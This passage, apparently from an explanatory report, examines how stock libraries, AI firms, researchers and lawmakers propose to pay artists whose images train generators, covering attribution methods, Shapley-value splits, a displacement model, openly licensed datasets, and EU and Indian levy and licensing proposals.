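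This kind of royalty should last longer than a share in a data sale. A developer that has bought a Shutterstock dataset may not need another, whereas Getty's contributors earn money for as long as customers use its generator. Their payments rise if the generator becomes more popular. But they receive nothing when a client uses Midjourney or another company's generator, even if that client used to buy their pictures from Getty.

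Getty was slow to pay. More than a year after the launch, Brutally Honest Microstock's *Where's the Pay?* (2024) complained that contributors to iStock, Getty's cheaper library, had received nothing from the generator. A reader later commented that the money had arrived but was "just pennies", and that contributors had to download a report to find the amount.

The size of the library makes larger payments unlikely. Getty would have to pay contributors $5.3 billion a year to cover a loss like Brandt's in the earlier example, about $27 a picture. That is more than five times Shutterstock's revenue for 2024.

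### Bria pays by estimated influence

Bria's scheme comes closer to what many artists mean by fair payment, because it tries to identify the pictures behind each output. Its software converts every training picture into numbers that describe features such as composition, style, objects and texture. When a customer generates an image, the software converts that image too and searches for the training pictures most like it, according to Bria's *Attribution Technology*. The search adds less than a twentieth of a second.

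Pictures that score above a threshold earn money. Bria says that unusual work earns more, that contributors share the revenue from common subjects, and that adding pictures to the catalogue does not reduce anyone's earnings. The last claim may be true for an artist with a rare subject. But if Bria adds another thousand watercolour hedgehogs, Brandt's hedgehogs become a common subject and she has to share the revenue.

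According to Digiday, Bria splits its revenue equally with the owners and creators of the data, and its chief executive, Yair Adato, compares the payments to Spotify's. Under that split, an image that sells for four cents leaves two cents to be shared among everyone whose work influenced it. To replace the $10,640 a year she lost, Brandt would need to be the only artist credited for 532,000 generated images a year. If she typically received 1% of the credit, she would need about 53 million.

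Bria gets its pictures through agreements with more than 30 data partners, including Getty, so some of that money may also go to a partner first, and an artist's income can depend on her contract with that partner. Bria also has to know about each generated image before it can pay anyone for it. It automatically tracks images made through its own service, but customers who run its models elsewhere have to report theirs through a separate Bria service.

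| Company | Money that contributors share | How the company divides it | What is known about payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 20% of data sales, on average | By the amount of each person's work in the datasets | Median of $0.0069 a picture in 2023 |
| Getty | A percentage of the generator's revenue | Among contributors to the training data | "Just pennies", according to one contributor |
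| Bria | Probably half of revenue | By estimated influence on each output | At most two cents per image, if the image sells for four |

### Why influence is hard to measure

A picture influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. The direct test is to retrain the generator without that picture, then give it the same prompt and starting noise. Bria (2026) reports training its FIBO model on 479 million images, so testing each one would take 479 million training runs.

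Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to run the test with less computation. They built each generator from many small models, each trained on a different part of the data. To find out what the generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every small model trained on it. They did this with 24 generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, and measured the largest change in an output that removing any one image could cause.

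The more pictures a generator had learned from, the less its output changed when Dai and Gifford removed some of them, including when they removed all of one artist's work. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting linked to Robert Campin, and removing Campin's work changed the picture substantially. Removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones from a set of 50,000 artworks hardly changed the output, according to Kaptur, a trade site about visual technology.

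To check whether their unusual generator had caused the result, they trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and saw the same decline. To test whether the effect shrank simply because one picture is a smaller part of a larger dataset, they divided the data into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew.

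The study raises a serious problem for Bria's method, which relies on resemblance. Dai and Gifford found the training picture most similar to an output, removed it from the training data and generated the image again. If the removed picture was still the closest match to the new image, it could not have caused the resemblance. Kaptur reports that the rate of such false matches approaches 100% as datasets grow. Under a scheme like Bria's, Brandt could earn money for a hedgehog image that the generator would have produced without her work.

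These generators were much smaller than commercial ones, and Dai and Gifford did not test Bria's software. Their result also does not apply to pictures that a model has memorised, because a near-copy can still be traced to its source. Other researchers are working on better estimates. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compared several methods and found that a method's lists of the most influential pictures for two different outputs usually shared between 2% and 7% of their entries. The methods evidently do not credit the same few pictures every time, though this does not prove that they credit the right ones.

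A payment rule can be useful even if it does not identify which pictures influenced a generated image. Libraries could use resemblance as a convention for sharing money, much as a music service pays by the number of plays, regardless of which song persuaded someone to subscribe. Bria's rule at least directs money to people who make the kind of picture that customers want. But Bria makes the stronger claim that its software measures influence.

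Another solution is to give each artist a separate model. Tess.Design's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* describes a marketplace that did this and paid artists a 50% royalty every time a customer used their style. The customer chose the artist, so nobody had to estimate how much each artist had influenced an image. The marketplace opened in May 2024 and closed in January 2026. This could suit artists whose style attracts buyers, but a publisher who wants any pleasant watercolour of a hedgehog has no reason to choose Brandt's model.

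### Dividing the money with the Shapley value

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing any single picture from the training data leaves an output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one picture. The artists may still have contributed as a group. If 1,000 illustrators supplied the watercolours a generator was trained on, losing one illustrator's work might not affect its watercolour images, but losing everyone's would. *Guda* (2026) therefore estimates the influence of whole groups of training pictures, such as those in one artistic style.

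Someone still has to divide the group's money among its members. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose paying copyright owners in proportion to their contributions. They measure these with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what people earn together. Each owner's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which the owners could join.

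Suppose a generator trained only on supplier A's pictures would earn $40, one trained only on supplier B's would earn $10, and one trained on both would earn $60.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | $40 | $20 |
| B first, then A | $50 | $10 |
| Average | $45 | $15 |

A receives $45 and B receives $15, which add up to the full $60 the generator earns. If each supplier instead received the amount the generator would lose without that supplier, A would be owed $50 and B $20, a total of $70, which is more than the generator earns.

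The Shapley value also pays artists whose work is replaceable. If A and B supply nearly identical pictures, and a generator earns $60 whether it is trained on one set or both, removing either artist doesn't reduce earnings. A rule based on removal would therefore pay them both zero. The Shapley value averages what each artist adds across the two orders in which they could join. The first to join adds $60 and the second adds nothing, so each receives $30. With 1,000 such suppliers, each would get six cents.

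Calculating these shares exactly is impractical for a real library because each combination of suppliers would need its own generator. The number of combinations grows from three with two suppliers to more than a billion with 30. Bria has more than 30 data partners, and each may represent thousands of artists. Any working scheme would have to estimate the shares from a small sample of combinations or use measurements that need less computation, which would bring back some of the uncertainty about influence.

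Even exact shares would not compensate artists for lost work, because the Shapley value measures how much an artist's pictures contribute to the generator, which may have little to do with how much income she loses to it. Brandt could lose six commissions a year to a model that learned almost nothing from her pictures. The method also does not set the total to be divided.

### A model of how payment can cost creators their sales

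Paying contributors might even make them lose sales faster. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, using a mathematical model of a platform that sells creators' pictures next to AI pictures. They based the platform's payment rule on Shutterstock's Contributor Fund.

Luo and colleagues' model has two creators, one of whom makes better pictures. It represents buyers' tastes as positions on a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker creator at 0 and the stronger one at 1. A buyer values a picture at its quality minus the buyer's distance from its creator, so to a buyer at 0.1, a picture of quality 0.6 from the weaker creator is worth 0.5. An AI picture can match any buyer's taste exactly. Its quality is a base level plus half the quality of each creator whose work the platform used for training.

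The platform sets one price for the two creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator receives a fixed share of her own sales and has a cost of staying on the platform, which is higher for better work. If her income does not cover that cost, she leaves and takes her training data with her.

Luo and colleagues compare two rules for training AI on creators' work. Under the first, anyone who sells on the platform must allow training and isn't paid for it. Under the second, creators can refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally.

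In the following example, the creators' pictures have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the AI's base quality is 0, and creators receive 30% of revenue. The cost of staying is 0.04 times quality, or 0.024 for the weaker creator. The table applies the model's formulas to these numbers.

| | Before AI | Unpaid training | Paid training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
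| Price of AI pictures | None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | None | 40% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income, before costs | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Stronger creator's income, before costs | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| Platform's profit | 0.172 | 0.448 | 0.492 |

When training is unpaid, the platform would prefer to sell more AI pictures, because it keeps the full 0.70 from each one but only 0.28 from a creator's picture priced at 0.40. Raising the price of creators' pictures to 0.50 would push buyers towards AI, but then only 10% of buyers would choose the weaker creator. Her income would fall to 0.015, below her cost of 0.024, so she would leave.

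If she left, AI quality would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, and buyers with tastes close to hers would have to work harder on their prompts. The platform's profit could not exceed 0.112, a quarter of what it earns if she stays. It therefore keeps the price at 0.40, where she just covers her costs. It would do this even if it didn't care about her livelihood, because it cannot have her data unless she sells enough pictures.

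Payment for training removes that restraint. The creators receive 30% of AI revenue, which is now 0.665. The weaker creator gets half of that share, almost 0.10, which is four times her cost of staying, so she no longer needs any sales to stay. The platform raises the price of creators' pictures to 0.75, more than any buyer would pay for hers. AI quality and the price of AI pictures are the same as before, so the higher price for human work causes all the additional displacement.

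She is still better off. With 100 buyers and a price unit worth $10, her income would rise from $24 to about $100. Using her right to refuse training would not bring back her sales, because no buyer would pay the new price for her pictures. Buyers are worse off, because most of them now buy an AI picture priced at exactly what it is worth to them. Their total benefit beyond what they pay falls from 0.10 to about 0.001.

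Better AI widens the difference between the two rules. If the base quality rose from 0 to 0.1, an AI picture would cost 0.80 under both rules. Unpaid creators' sales would not change. Paid creators would lose their remaining buyers, but each would receive 0.12 from AI revenue. In the model, payment gives creators an income that grows as AI improves, but they keep more sales when training is unpaid.

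In this example, the platform earns more when it pays creators, so no law is needed to make it pay. A law would be needed if creators were cheaper to keep. With a cost factor of 0.03 instead of 0.04, the platform would make about 0.53 without payment and 0.49 with it, so it would not pay voluntarily.

### How far the model applies to real libraries

Some Shutterstock contributors are already in a position similar to the weaker creator's. Since June 2023, the company has accepted some pictures only for datasets, including ones it would reject for its ordinary marketplace. Contributors can earn money from these pictures through training but not through sales.

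The payments in the model are unrealistically large, however. In the model, two creators share 30% of AI revenue, while Shutterstock has divided its fund among hundreds of thousands of people. A payment of $2.76 would not persuade Brandt to paint new pictures for a library that no longer sold her work. To get new paintings from her, the library must either preserve some of her sales or pay her much more for training.

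Even when a platform doesn't pay for training, the risk of losing pictures already in its library may do little to stop it from taking their creators' customers. Leaving 400 old paintings on a website costs Brandt almost nothing, so she has little reason to remove them when sales fall. In the example, as the cost of staying approaches zero, so does the weaker creator's share of buyers under unpaid training, because the platform can take nearly all her customers without losing her data.

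One person's threat to leave also matters much more in a market with two creators than in one with many. Dai and Gifford's results suggest that a large generator would hardly change if a single contributor left. The model fits better if each creator stands for a large group that can leave together, such as all of a library's illustrators. Contributors would also need somewhere to go. Ray (2026) reports in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* that Getty abandoned its plan to merge with Shutterstock after a regulatory obstacle in the UK, so contributors can still move from one to the other.

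Some of the other assumptions matter less. Luo and colleagues also tried dividing the AI revenue by each creator's contribution to quality. In the example, this would reduce the weaker creator's payment from 0.100 to 0.086 and leave prices and sales unchanged. If her pictures improved the AI very little, though, this rule could pay her too little to stay, while equal shares would still pay her enough. Difficult prompting can also protect her sales. She would regain some buyers if the effort of getting a suitable AI picture was equivalent to adding more than about 0.24, or a third, to its price. Generators that work well with simple prompts make that less likely.

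The model also assumes a single price for all creators' pictures. A library that could charge less for the weaker creator's work might keep some of her buyers. Luo and colleagues do not study whether creators who are paid for training would keep making new pictures.

### If the AI does not need these creators

The most important assumption is that the platform's AI cannot earn money without these creators' pictures, and that a creator who leaves takes her pictures with her. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures, as Adobe may have under its perpetual licence, has less reason to protect sales.

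Suppose the example is changed so that AI quality stays at 0.7 even if the creators leave, because the platform can keep using their old pictures. Every buyer will pay 0.70 for an AI picture, and the platform keeps all of it if it has no duty to pay for training. Even the buyer closest to the stronger creator would pay at most 0.80 for one of her pictures, of which the platform would keep 0.56. The platform therefore does best by pricing both creators out of the market and selling AI pictures to every buyer, so the creators earn nothing.

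A duty to pay creators for the continued use of their old pictures would then help them without reducing their sales. The platform would keep only 0.49 from each AI picture, so it would again set the price of creators' pictures at 0.75. Each creator would receive about 0.10 from AI revenue, and the stronger creator would get back 5% of buyers, so payment slightly reduces displacement in this version.

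If the platform can reach the same quality with other people's pictures, the duty does not help these two creators. The platform can delete their work, owe them nothing and still sell AI pictures to all their former customers.

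## Datasets of public-domain and openly licensed images

Millions of photographs and paintings are free for anyone to use because their copyright has expired or their owners chose an open licence. A developer who trains only on these images needs no contract with a stock library and owes no fees. A platform that can train on them does not have to pay its own contributors.

Some developers tried training models on public-domain and openly licensed images within a year of Stable Diffusion's release. Willison (2023), in *23rd March 2023*, welcomed Mitsua Diffusion One as the "vegan" AI model he had long wanted to try. Its training images seemed to come mainly from museums that had released their collections for free use. Later projects were much larger.

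### CommonCanvas

*CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) started with 100 million pictures and other files from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work for free on certain conditions. It excluded pictures whose owners did not allow altered versions. Of the 67 million that remained, 26.2 million were open to commercial use.

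Fewer than a third of the pictures came with any text, and that text was often only a title or a web address. The team therefore used another AI model, BLIP-2, to write a short caption for each picture. They call this "telephoning", after the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it to one another. BLIP-2 describes a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", so a generator trained on that caption does not learn to connect the drawing with the name Snoopy. If the dataset included a painting of a badger by Hanna Brandt, the invented watercolour illustrator, the caption would probably not name her either.

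To find out how many images a generator needs, the team trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of LAION, the web dataset used to train the original. Automated quality scores were about the same with 1.1 billion, 90 million and 10 million images, and fell only with one million.

People who compared pictures made by CommonCanvas and Stable Diffusion 2 from the same prompt preferred the smaller CommonCanvas models 37% to 38% of the time. A larger CommonCanvas model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, but its main network was about three times as large, and its training data included 41 million photographs not licensed for commercial use. The version trained only on commercially usable pictures lost more than 60% of its comparisons.

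These are early results. Stable Diffusion 2 came out in 2022, and leading generators have improved greatly since then. CommonCanvas was also weaker at faces and paintings, and the photographs it was trained on were already about a decade old.

### Public Domain 12M

The company Spawning avoided licence conditions by using only pictures marked as public domain or CC0, a Creative Commons label for works whose owners have given up their rights. Spawning gathered about 38 million of these pictures, according to *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024). Museums, libraries and archives supplied 23.1 million, Wikimedia Commons, which hosts the pictures on Wikipedia, supplied 11.3 million, and iNaturalist, where people post photographs of plants and animals, supplied 3.2 million.

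Spawning reduced these to 12.4 million images. It filtered out scanned pages, duplicates, very small images and offensive material, then used software to rate how attractive the rest were and dropped the lower half. It waited two weeks before taking new uploads from Wikimedia and iNaturalist so that volunteers had time to catch mistakes. It also checked the images' web addresses against its register of about two billion addresses whose owners had opted out of AI training, and found no matches. In one older web dataset, a quarter of the addresses were on the register.

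An AI model wrote these captions too, which created a risk that Meyer and colleagues call "style leakage". The model might caption a nineteenth-century painting with the name of a living artist who paints in a similar way. A user could then type that artist's name and get a consistent style, even though the dataset contained none of the artist's work. Spawning therefore checked the captions against Midjourney's list of artists and removed the names of any who were still alive after 1954. Copyright law probably did not require this, but removing the names makes it harder to imitate artists by name.

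Spawning keeps its own copies of the pictures in its dataset, whereas pictures on LAION's list can disappear or change. Anyone can search Spawning's pictures and flag a problem. Spawning hides a flagged picture until someone has reviewed it, then restores it or replaces it with a similar one. Each picture has a public record of changes.

The collection also leans towards older, Western pictures. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, about a generator trained on public-domain images, the interviewer asks whether it will be able to draw a modern city or neon lights. Jordan Meyer of Spawning names image quality as one of three main hurdles. He also says one advantage for artists who train the generator further on their own work is that theirs will be the only copyrighted work used to train it.

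### What an open licence leaves unclear

Artists should have no copyright claim over training on pictures that really are in the public domain. Other free licences come with conditions written without image generators in mind.

| Label | What the owner asks for | What is unclear for a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain or CC0 | Nothing | Whether the label is correct |
| Attribution | Credit | Whether each output must credit the photographers, and how |
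| ShareAlike | The same licence on adapted versions | Whether the model or its output is an adapted version |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | Whether a company can sell pictures from a model trained for research |
| No derivatives | No sharing of altered versions | Whether sharing a trained model breaks this condition |

A developer can ignore these conditions if American courts decide that training is fair use, because it would not need the owner's permission. Otherwise, the developer of a generator trained on 26 million Flickr photographs might have to credit a very large number of people.

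Copyright labels can also be wrong. Someone could scan one of Brandt's paintings, upload it to Flickr and give it an open licence. That licence would be invalid because only Brandt can license the painting, and relying on it in good faith would not by itself excuse a developer who copied the image. Spawning's staff looked at just over 0.1% of Public Domain 12M, or roughly 12,400 images, partly to find such errors. If one label in 2,000 were wrong, their sample would be expected to contain about six wrong labels and the whole dataset about 6,200.

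A correct licence covers only the rights of the person who gave it. A photographer can license her picture of a man dressed as Spider-Man, but not the character. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by a version of CommonCanvas, one of them from the prompt "Spider Man". The paper says the training data contained no copyrighted pictures of these characters, yet it shows a picture of Spider-Man and one of Mickey Mouse from the dataset. Photographs of costumes, toys or statues may explain this.

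Openly licensed training data does not guarantee lawful output. Gokaslan and colleagues found that CommonCanvas, which was trained on such data, could produce likenesses of Elsa from *Frozen* and of some real people, though less readily than Stable Diffusion 2. A company that uses such pictures in an advert could face claims over copyright, trade marks or the right of publicity.

The machine-written captions raise another difficulty, because BLIP-2 was trained on 400 million pictures and captions from a LAION dataset. CommonCanvas was not trained on those pictures, but it benefited from what BLIP-2 had learned from them. Its text encoder, the part that interprets prompts, also came from a model trained on LAION. Gokaslan and colleagues reply that the captions lose most of the detail in a picture, and that such short phrases are often not protected by copyright. That is a good legal argument,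 but it will not satisfy an artist who objects to any use of her work without consent.

### Certification by Fairly Trained

Customers cannot check millions of licences themselves. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, certifies models whose developers did not train on copyrighted work without a licence. It accepts four kinds of training data:

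- work supplied for training under a contract with someone who has the right to license it
- work under an open licence that allows the intended use
- work in the public domain worldwide
- work the developer owns

Fairly Trained does not certify a model whose developer relies on fair use. Developers also have to show that they check the rights to their data and keep records of what they used. Bria was among the first companies to be certified.

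Fairly Trained's certificate gives customers more assurance than a developer's own claim, though the organization relies mainly on what the developer submits and does not inspect every picture. Customers can also infer little from the certificate about artists' income, because the contract can be with a stock library instead of the artist, the standard sets no minimum payment, and a developer could qualify using only paintings old enough to be in the public domain.

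### F Lite and newer models

By 2025 much larger models trained on cleared pictures were available. On 29 April, the Spanish stock-image company Freepik and the AI company Fal released F Lite, which anyone can download. Freepik reports training it on about 80 million licensed pictures from its own library, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips for two months, or about 92,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost around $230,000, which many companies could afford. This estimate excludes staff, failed experiments and the pictures.

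PetaPixel's *Freepik’s AI Image Generator Was Not Trained on Stolen Images* (2025) reports that F Lite was not the best generator of its time and that Freepik had not set out to beat Midjourney. F Lite did poorly with skin texture, complicated poses, short prompts and lettering. The Decoder's *F Lite is an open AI image model built for copyright safety* compared the two generators on a prompt for a photograph of a red-bearded man dancing in the rain. F Lite's picture had a "retro, early-AI feel", while Midjourney's hardly looked artificial.

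Freepik blames these faults on limited data and computing power. It says F Lite is strongest at illustrations and vector graphics, the clean-edged drawings common in logos and icons, because Freepik's library contains so many of them. Illustrators may therefore face more competition from F Lite than photographers do.

Even F Lite uses two parts that were not trained on Freepik's pictures: a language component called T5 XXL and an image compressor from another generator, Flux Schnell (Ryu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *F Lite*). The claim about licensed data covers only the training that Freepik and Fal did themselves.

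Bria has since trained its FIBO model on far more pictures and released a version with more realistic textures in August 2026. The ranking discussed earlier suggests that models trained on cleared pictures, which once trailed Stable Diffusion 2, now match much better models but remain well behind the leading ones.

### Learning a style from a few paintings

Some artists hope that keeping their work out of training data will protect their style. To test how much art a generator needs in its training data, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained one almost entirely on photographs. Their study, *Opt-In Art*, was earlier titled *Art-Free Generative Models*.

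The researchers took a dataset of photographs with machine-written captions and removed those that seemed to include art, such as a tapestry on a wall, which left about 9.1 million. One of them checked 10,000 of these and found art or design in about 0.7%, mostly sculptures and logos. They estimate that a third of the pictures used to train an early version of Stable Diffusion contained artwork. They also trained the image compressor from scratch and used a text encoder trained only on text.

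They then chose 17 artists and gave the generator between 9 and 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average. They left the original weights alone and trained a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, for each artist. The training minimised

total error = style error + 50 × content error

The style error measures how well the generator removes noise from one of the artist's paintings when the caption ends with "in the style of" and a made-up word. The content error measures how far its predictions have moved from the original generator's when the caption leaves that phrase out. The adapter therefore learns to connect the style with the made-up word rather than with the subjects of the paintings, such as trees. Without the content error, a software score for similarity of style fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

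The imitations were fairly good. The researchers showed 42 people real paintings by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. People chose the new method's picture in 76% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. But they chose Stable Diffusion's picture more than two thirds of the time when it used a stronger technique for copying style from an example, so training on a lot of art still helped.

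The researchers also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission. He called the results "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time". He thought the compositions were weak but said people who knew his work would recognise his style in them.

Keeping Brandt's 400 paintings out of a generator's original training data would therefore not protect her style for long, because anyone could copy about 20 of them from her website and train an adapter. Copying them to imitate her might support a copyright claim, but she would first have to find the person, and someone training an adapter at home may leave no public trace.

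Even that copying is unnecessary for a generic watercolour hedgehog. Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle*, about a hedgehog, was published in 1905, and its copyright has expired in Britain and the United States. A developer could train an adapter on Potter's watercolours without asking permission.

Developers may even be able to train image generators without human art. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) is an early demonstration of painting styles developed from photographs and a simulation of the artistic medium. It expresses the hope that artists will worry less about imitation if generators depend less on their work. But developers would also have less reason to license artists' work, and clients could still use generated images instead of hiring artists.

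### How photographers reacted on Unsplash

Openly licensed collections depend on people sharing their work, and people may stop sharing it if companies use it to train AI. Unsplash is a photography website whose contributors let anyone use most of their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs for uses that included training commercial AI. It did not pay the photographers or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures.

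*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 contributors whose work was in Unsplash's dataset with 3,754 whose suitable photographs Unsplash had left out. Unsplash's query stopped at 25,000 pictures and did not specify an order, so the choice among suitable photographs was close to random.

Those in the dataset had been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month. After the release, they uploaded 1.1 fewer than expected from the change in the other group, a fall of 38%. They were also slightly more likely to leave the site. Some reacted more strongly than others:

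- Contributors with several pictures in the dataset cut their uploads by 45%, and those with only one by 22%.
- The overall reduction grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out.
- Contributors with professional equipment, and those who advertised themselves for hire, cut back more than others.

The photographers had not given up photography, since a smaller group who also used Instagram did not post less there. Those in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid programme that forbids AI training. This suggests that many objected to AI training on their work, although they had already let people use it for free.

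The size of the fall is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the people in the dataset had been far more active than the other group. On one measure, they had averaged 3.44 uploads a month, compared with 1.33. If both groups had halved their uploads for some unrelated reason, their averages would have fallen by 1.72 and 0.67, a difference of 1.05, which is almost the whole estimated effect. Peukert and colleagues found broadly similar results when they compared proportional changes, but that method was sensitive to a few very active contributors. The two groups' uploads had moved in parallel for 18 months beforehand, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

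The study estimates that the supply of new pictures would have fallen by 39% if Unsplash had released its whole catalogue for commercial AI, assuming everyone had reacted like the nature photographers. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that the actual release had smaller effects over three years, with the variety of new images falling by around 4% and repetition rising by 2.5%.

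Withholding new photographs gives contributors some bargaining power, but probably not much. Developers can keep the pictures they have already downloaded, and contributors cannot withdraw a Creative Commons licence from people who follow its terms. The CommonCanvas tests suggest that a developer could lose most of a large collection before the quality of its generated images suffered, at least with the smaller generators of the time. Contributors have more power when they photograph subjects that change, such as phones, cars and city streets.

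### How free pictures affect artists' pay

Almost nobody whose work is in a free dataset is paid for it. Most of the painters in museum collections are dead, and people who choose an open licence usually agree to forgo a fee. Freepik's announcement of F Lite mentions no payment to the artists whose work is in its library.

Datasets of public-domain and openly licensed images may also reduce what other artists can charge to license their work. Suppose a developer could earn $10 million from a generator trained on free pictures, or $12 million if it added a stock library's collection. It would pay at most $2 million for the licence, even if it could earn $11 million from a generator trained on the library's pictures alone. The better the free alternative becomes, the less the library and its contributors can charge. A court ruling that required permission for training would make licensed pictures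 more valuable, but it would also give developers more reason to improve generators trained on free ones.

These generators can take commissions from artists just as others can. Fal's *F Lite* gives a price of 2.5 cents per megapixel (a million pixels), so a publisher could generate 100 one-megapixel pictures of hedgehogs for $2.50. Some buyers may still find the quality too low, particularly if they want realistic photographs or modern subjects. A fashion illustrator therefore has more to offer than Brandt, because images from 1905 are still a good guide to how hedgehogs look but not to current clothes.

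## Payment fixed by law and terms won by unions

A developer who trains a generator on Beatrix Potter's out-of-copyright watercolours needs nobody's permission. If a publisher then uses that generator instead of hiring a watercolour illustrator, the illustrator has no copyright claim against the developer or the publisher. A parliament could still make AI companies pay into a fund for artists, and a union could negotiate limits on how an employer uses AI, without any artist having to win a lawsuit.

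### The opt-out in European law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. The owner of a picture on the web should reserve it in a form that software can read. A developer who wants to use a reserved work needs permission, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) explains. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. A case before the EU's highest court, between a Hungarian publisher and Google, may clarify how the exception applies to AI.

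Brandt could reserve her rights by adding a few lines to robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid. Some programs ignore it. It also covers only her own site, so it would not protect the copy of her fox painting on a calendar seller's page. The Commission is studying a central register that would identify pictures by their content, wherever they appear.

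The photographer Robert Kneschke, who collected the Shutterstock payout figures, found one of his own pictures on LAION's list. The stock agency that displayed the picture had banned automated downloading, but the ban was written in ordinary English. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because it was not convinced that software in 2021 could recognize such a sentence as a reservation of rights.

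Even a perfect opt-out would not by itself get anyone paid. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes the choice as "exclusion or uncompensated use". If Brandt does nothing, developers may use her paintings for free. If she opts out, they can leave her out, and losing 400 paintings from two billion pictures would matter little to most of them, so only owners of large collections can expect an offer.

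An illustrator may not find out whether a developer used her work. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but under the Commission's template they need to name only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. An illustrator's small website would probably not be among them.

In *The Battle for Data*, a study funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a balanced approach that gives developers access and lets owners keep control. Biga acknowledges that easier access means less direct benefit for owners, but points out that copyright still applies to what a generator produces. This helps Brandt if a generator copies her fox, but not if a client uses one instead of hiring her for the hedgehog commission.

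### Proposals for payment by law

Many European countries charge a levy on phones and other devices that people can use to copy music, films or pictures for themselves. Buyers pay a little more for the device, without anyone checking what they copy, and collecting societies, which manage rights for many creators at once, share out the money. CEPA's *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI* presents this levy as a precedent for AI.

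In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) proposes a similar levy on generative AI. Developers would not pay for training, but companies would pay collecting societies once they offered systems whose output can replace human writing and art. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the levy is meant to compensate authors for lost market share and income.

This timing would help startups, which would owe nothing until they had a product to sell, whereas a training fee would be due before they had earned anything. It would also make the levy apply to every company that sells in Europe, wherever it trained its model. That would avoid the problem of training abroad, which led Getty to drop its training claim in London.

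The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, asks the Commission to help each creative sector set up voluntary collective licences, under which one body licenses many owners' works, and to look for a way to pay for past training. Parliament opposes letting developers buy a worldwide licence for a flat fee, and it insists that owners keep the right to refuse. *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (Lacourt, 2026) reports that the resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

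Parliament's other requests could make refusals easier to enforce. Developers would have to list each protected work they had used. If a developer did not, courts would presume it had used the disputed work unless it proved otherwise, and a developer that lost would pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. These rules would help Brandt far more than a list of large websites.

The Commission has promised only to explore new measures on licensing while it reviews the 2019 directive. In its consultation, it says it wants to improve creators' pay and also make it easier for developers to get protected works. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, replies that these aims conflict and that individual licences cannot cover most of the material used in training. It proposes a collective payment tied to model training. The French AI company Mistral has also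 called for a European content levy, so at least one developer would accept some version of the idea.

India's proposal would go further in removing the right to refuse. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended a compulsory licence that would let developers train AI on any work they had lawful access to, with no opt-out for owners. Developers that earned money from their models would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a new central body would collect the royalties and distribute them, mainly through collecting societies.

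The Indian committee rejected an opt-out partly because small creators would struggle to use one. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, dissented and preferred to let AI developers train on works for free unless rights holders opt out. The committee's plan would require a change to India's Copyright Act.

| Approach | Who pays, and on what | Who shares out the money | Status |
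|---|---|---|---|
| EU opt-out | Nobody, unless a developer buys a licence | Nobody | In force |
| European Parliament resolution | Developers, at negotiated rates | Owners or collecting societies | Non-binding; Commission reviewing the law |
| Senftleben's levy | Companies that offer generators, on output | Collecting societies | Academic proposal |
| India's compulsory licence | Developers, on worldwide revenue | A new central body | Committee proposal |

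In the United States, Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, proposed combining a simple opt-out with a levy on AI companies.

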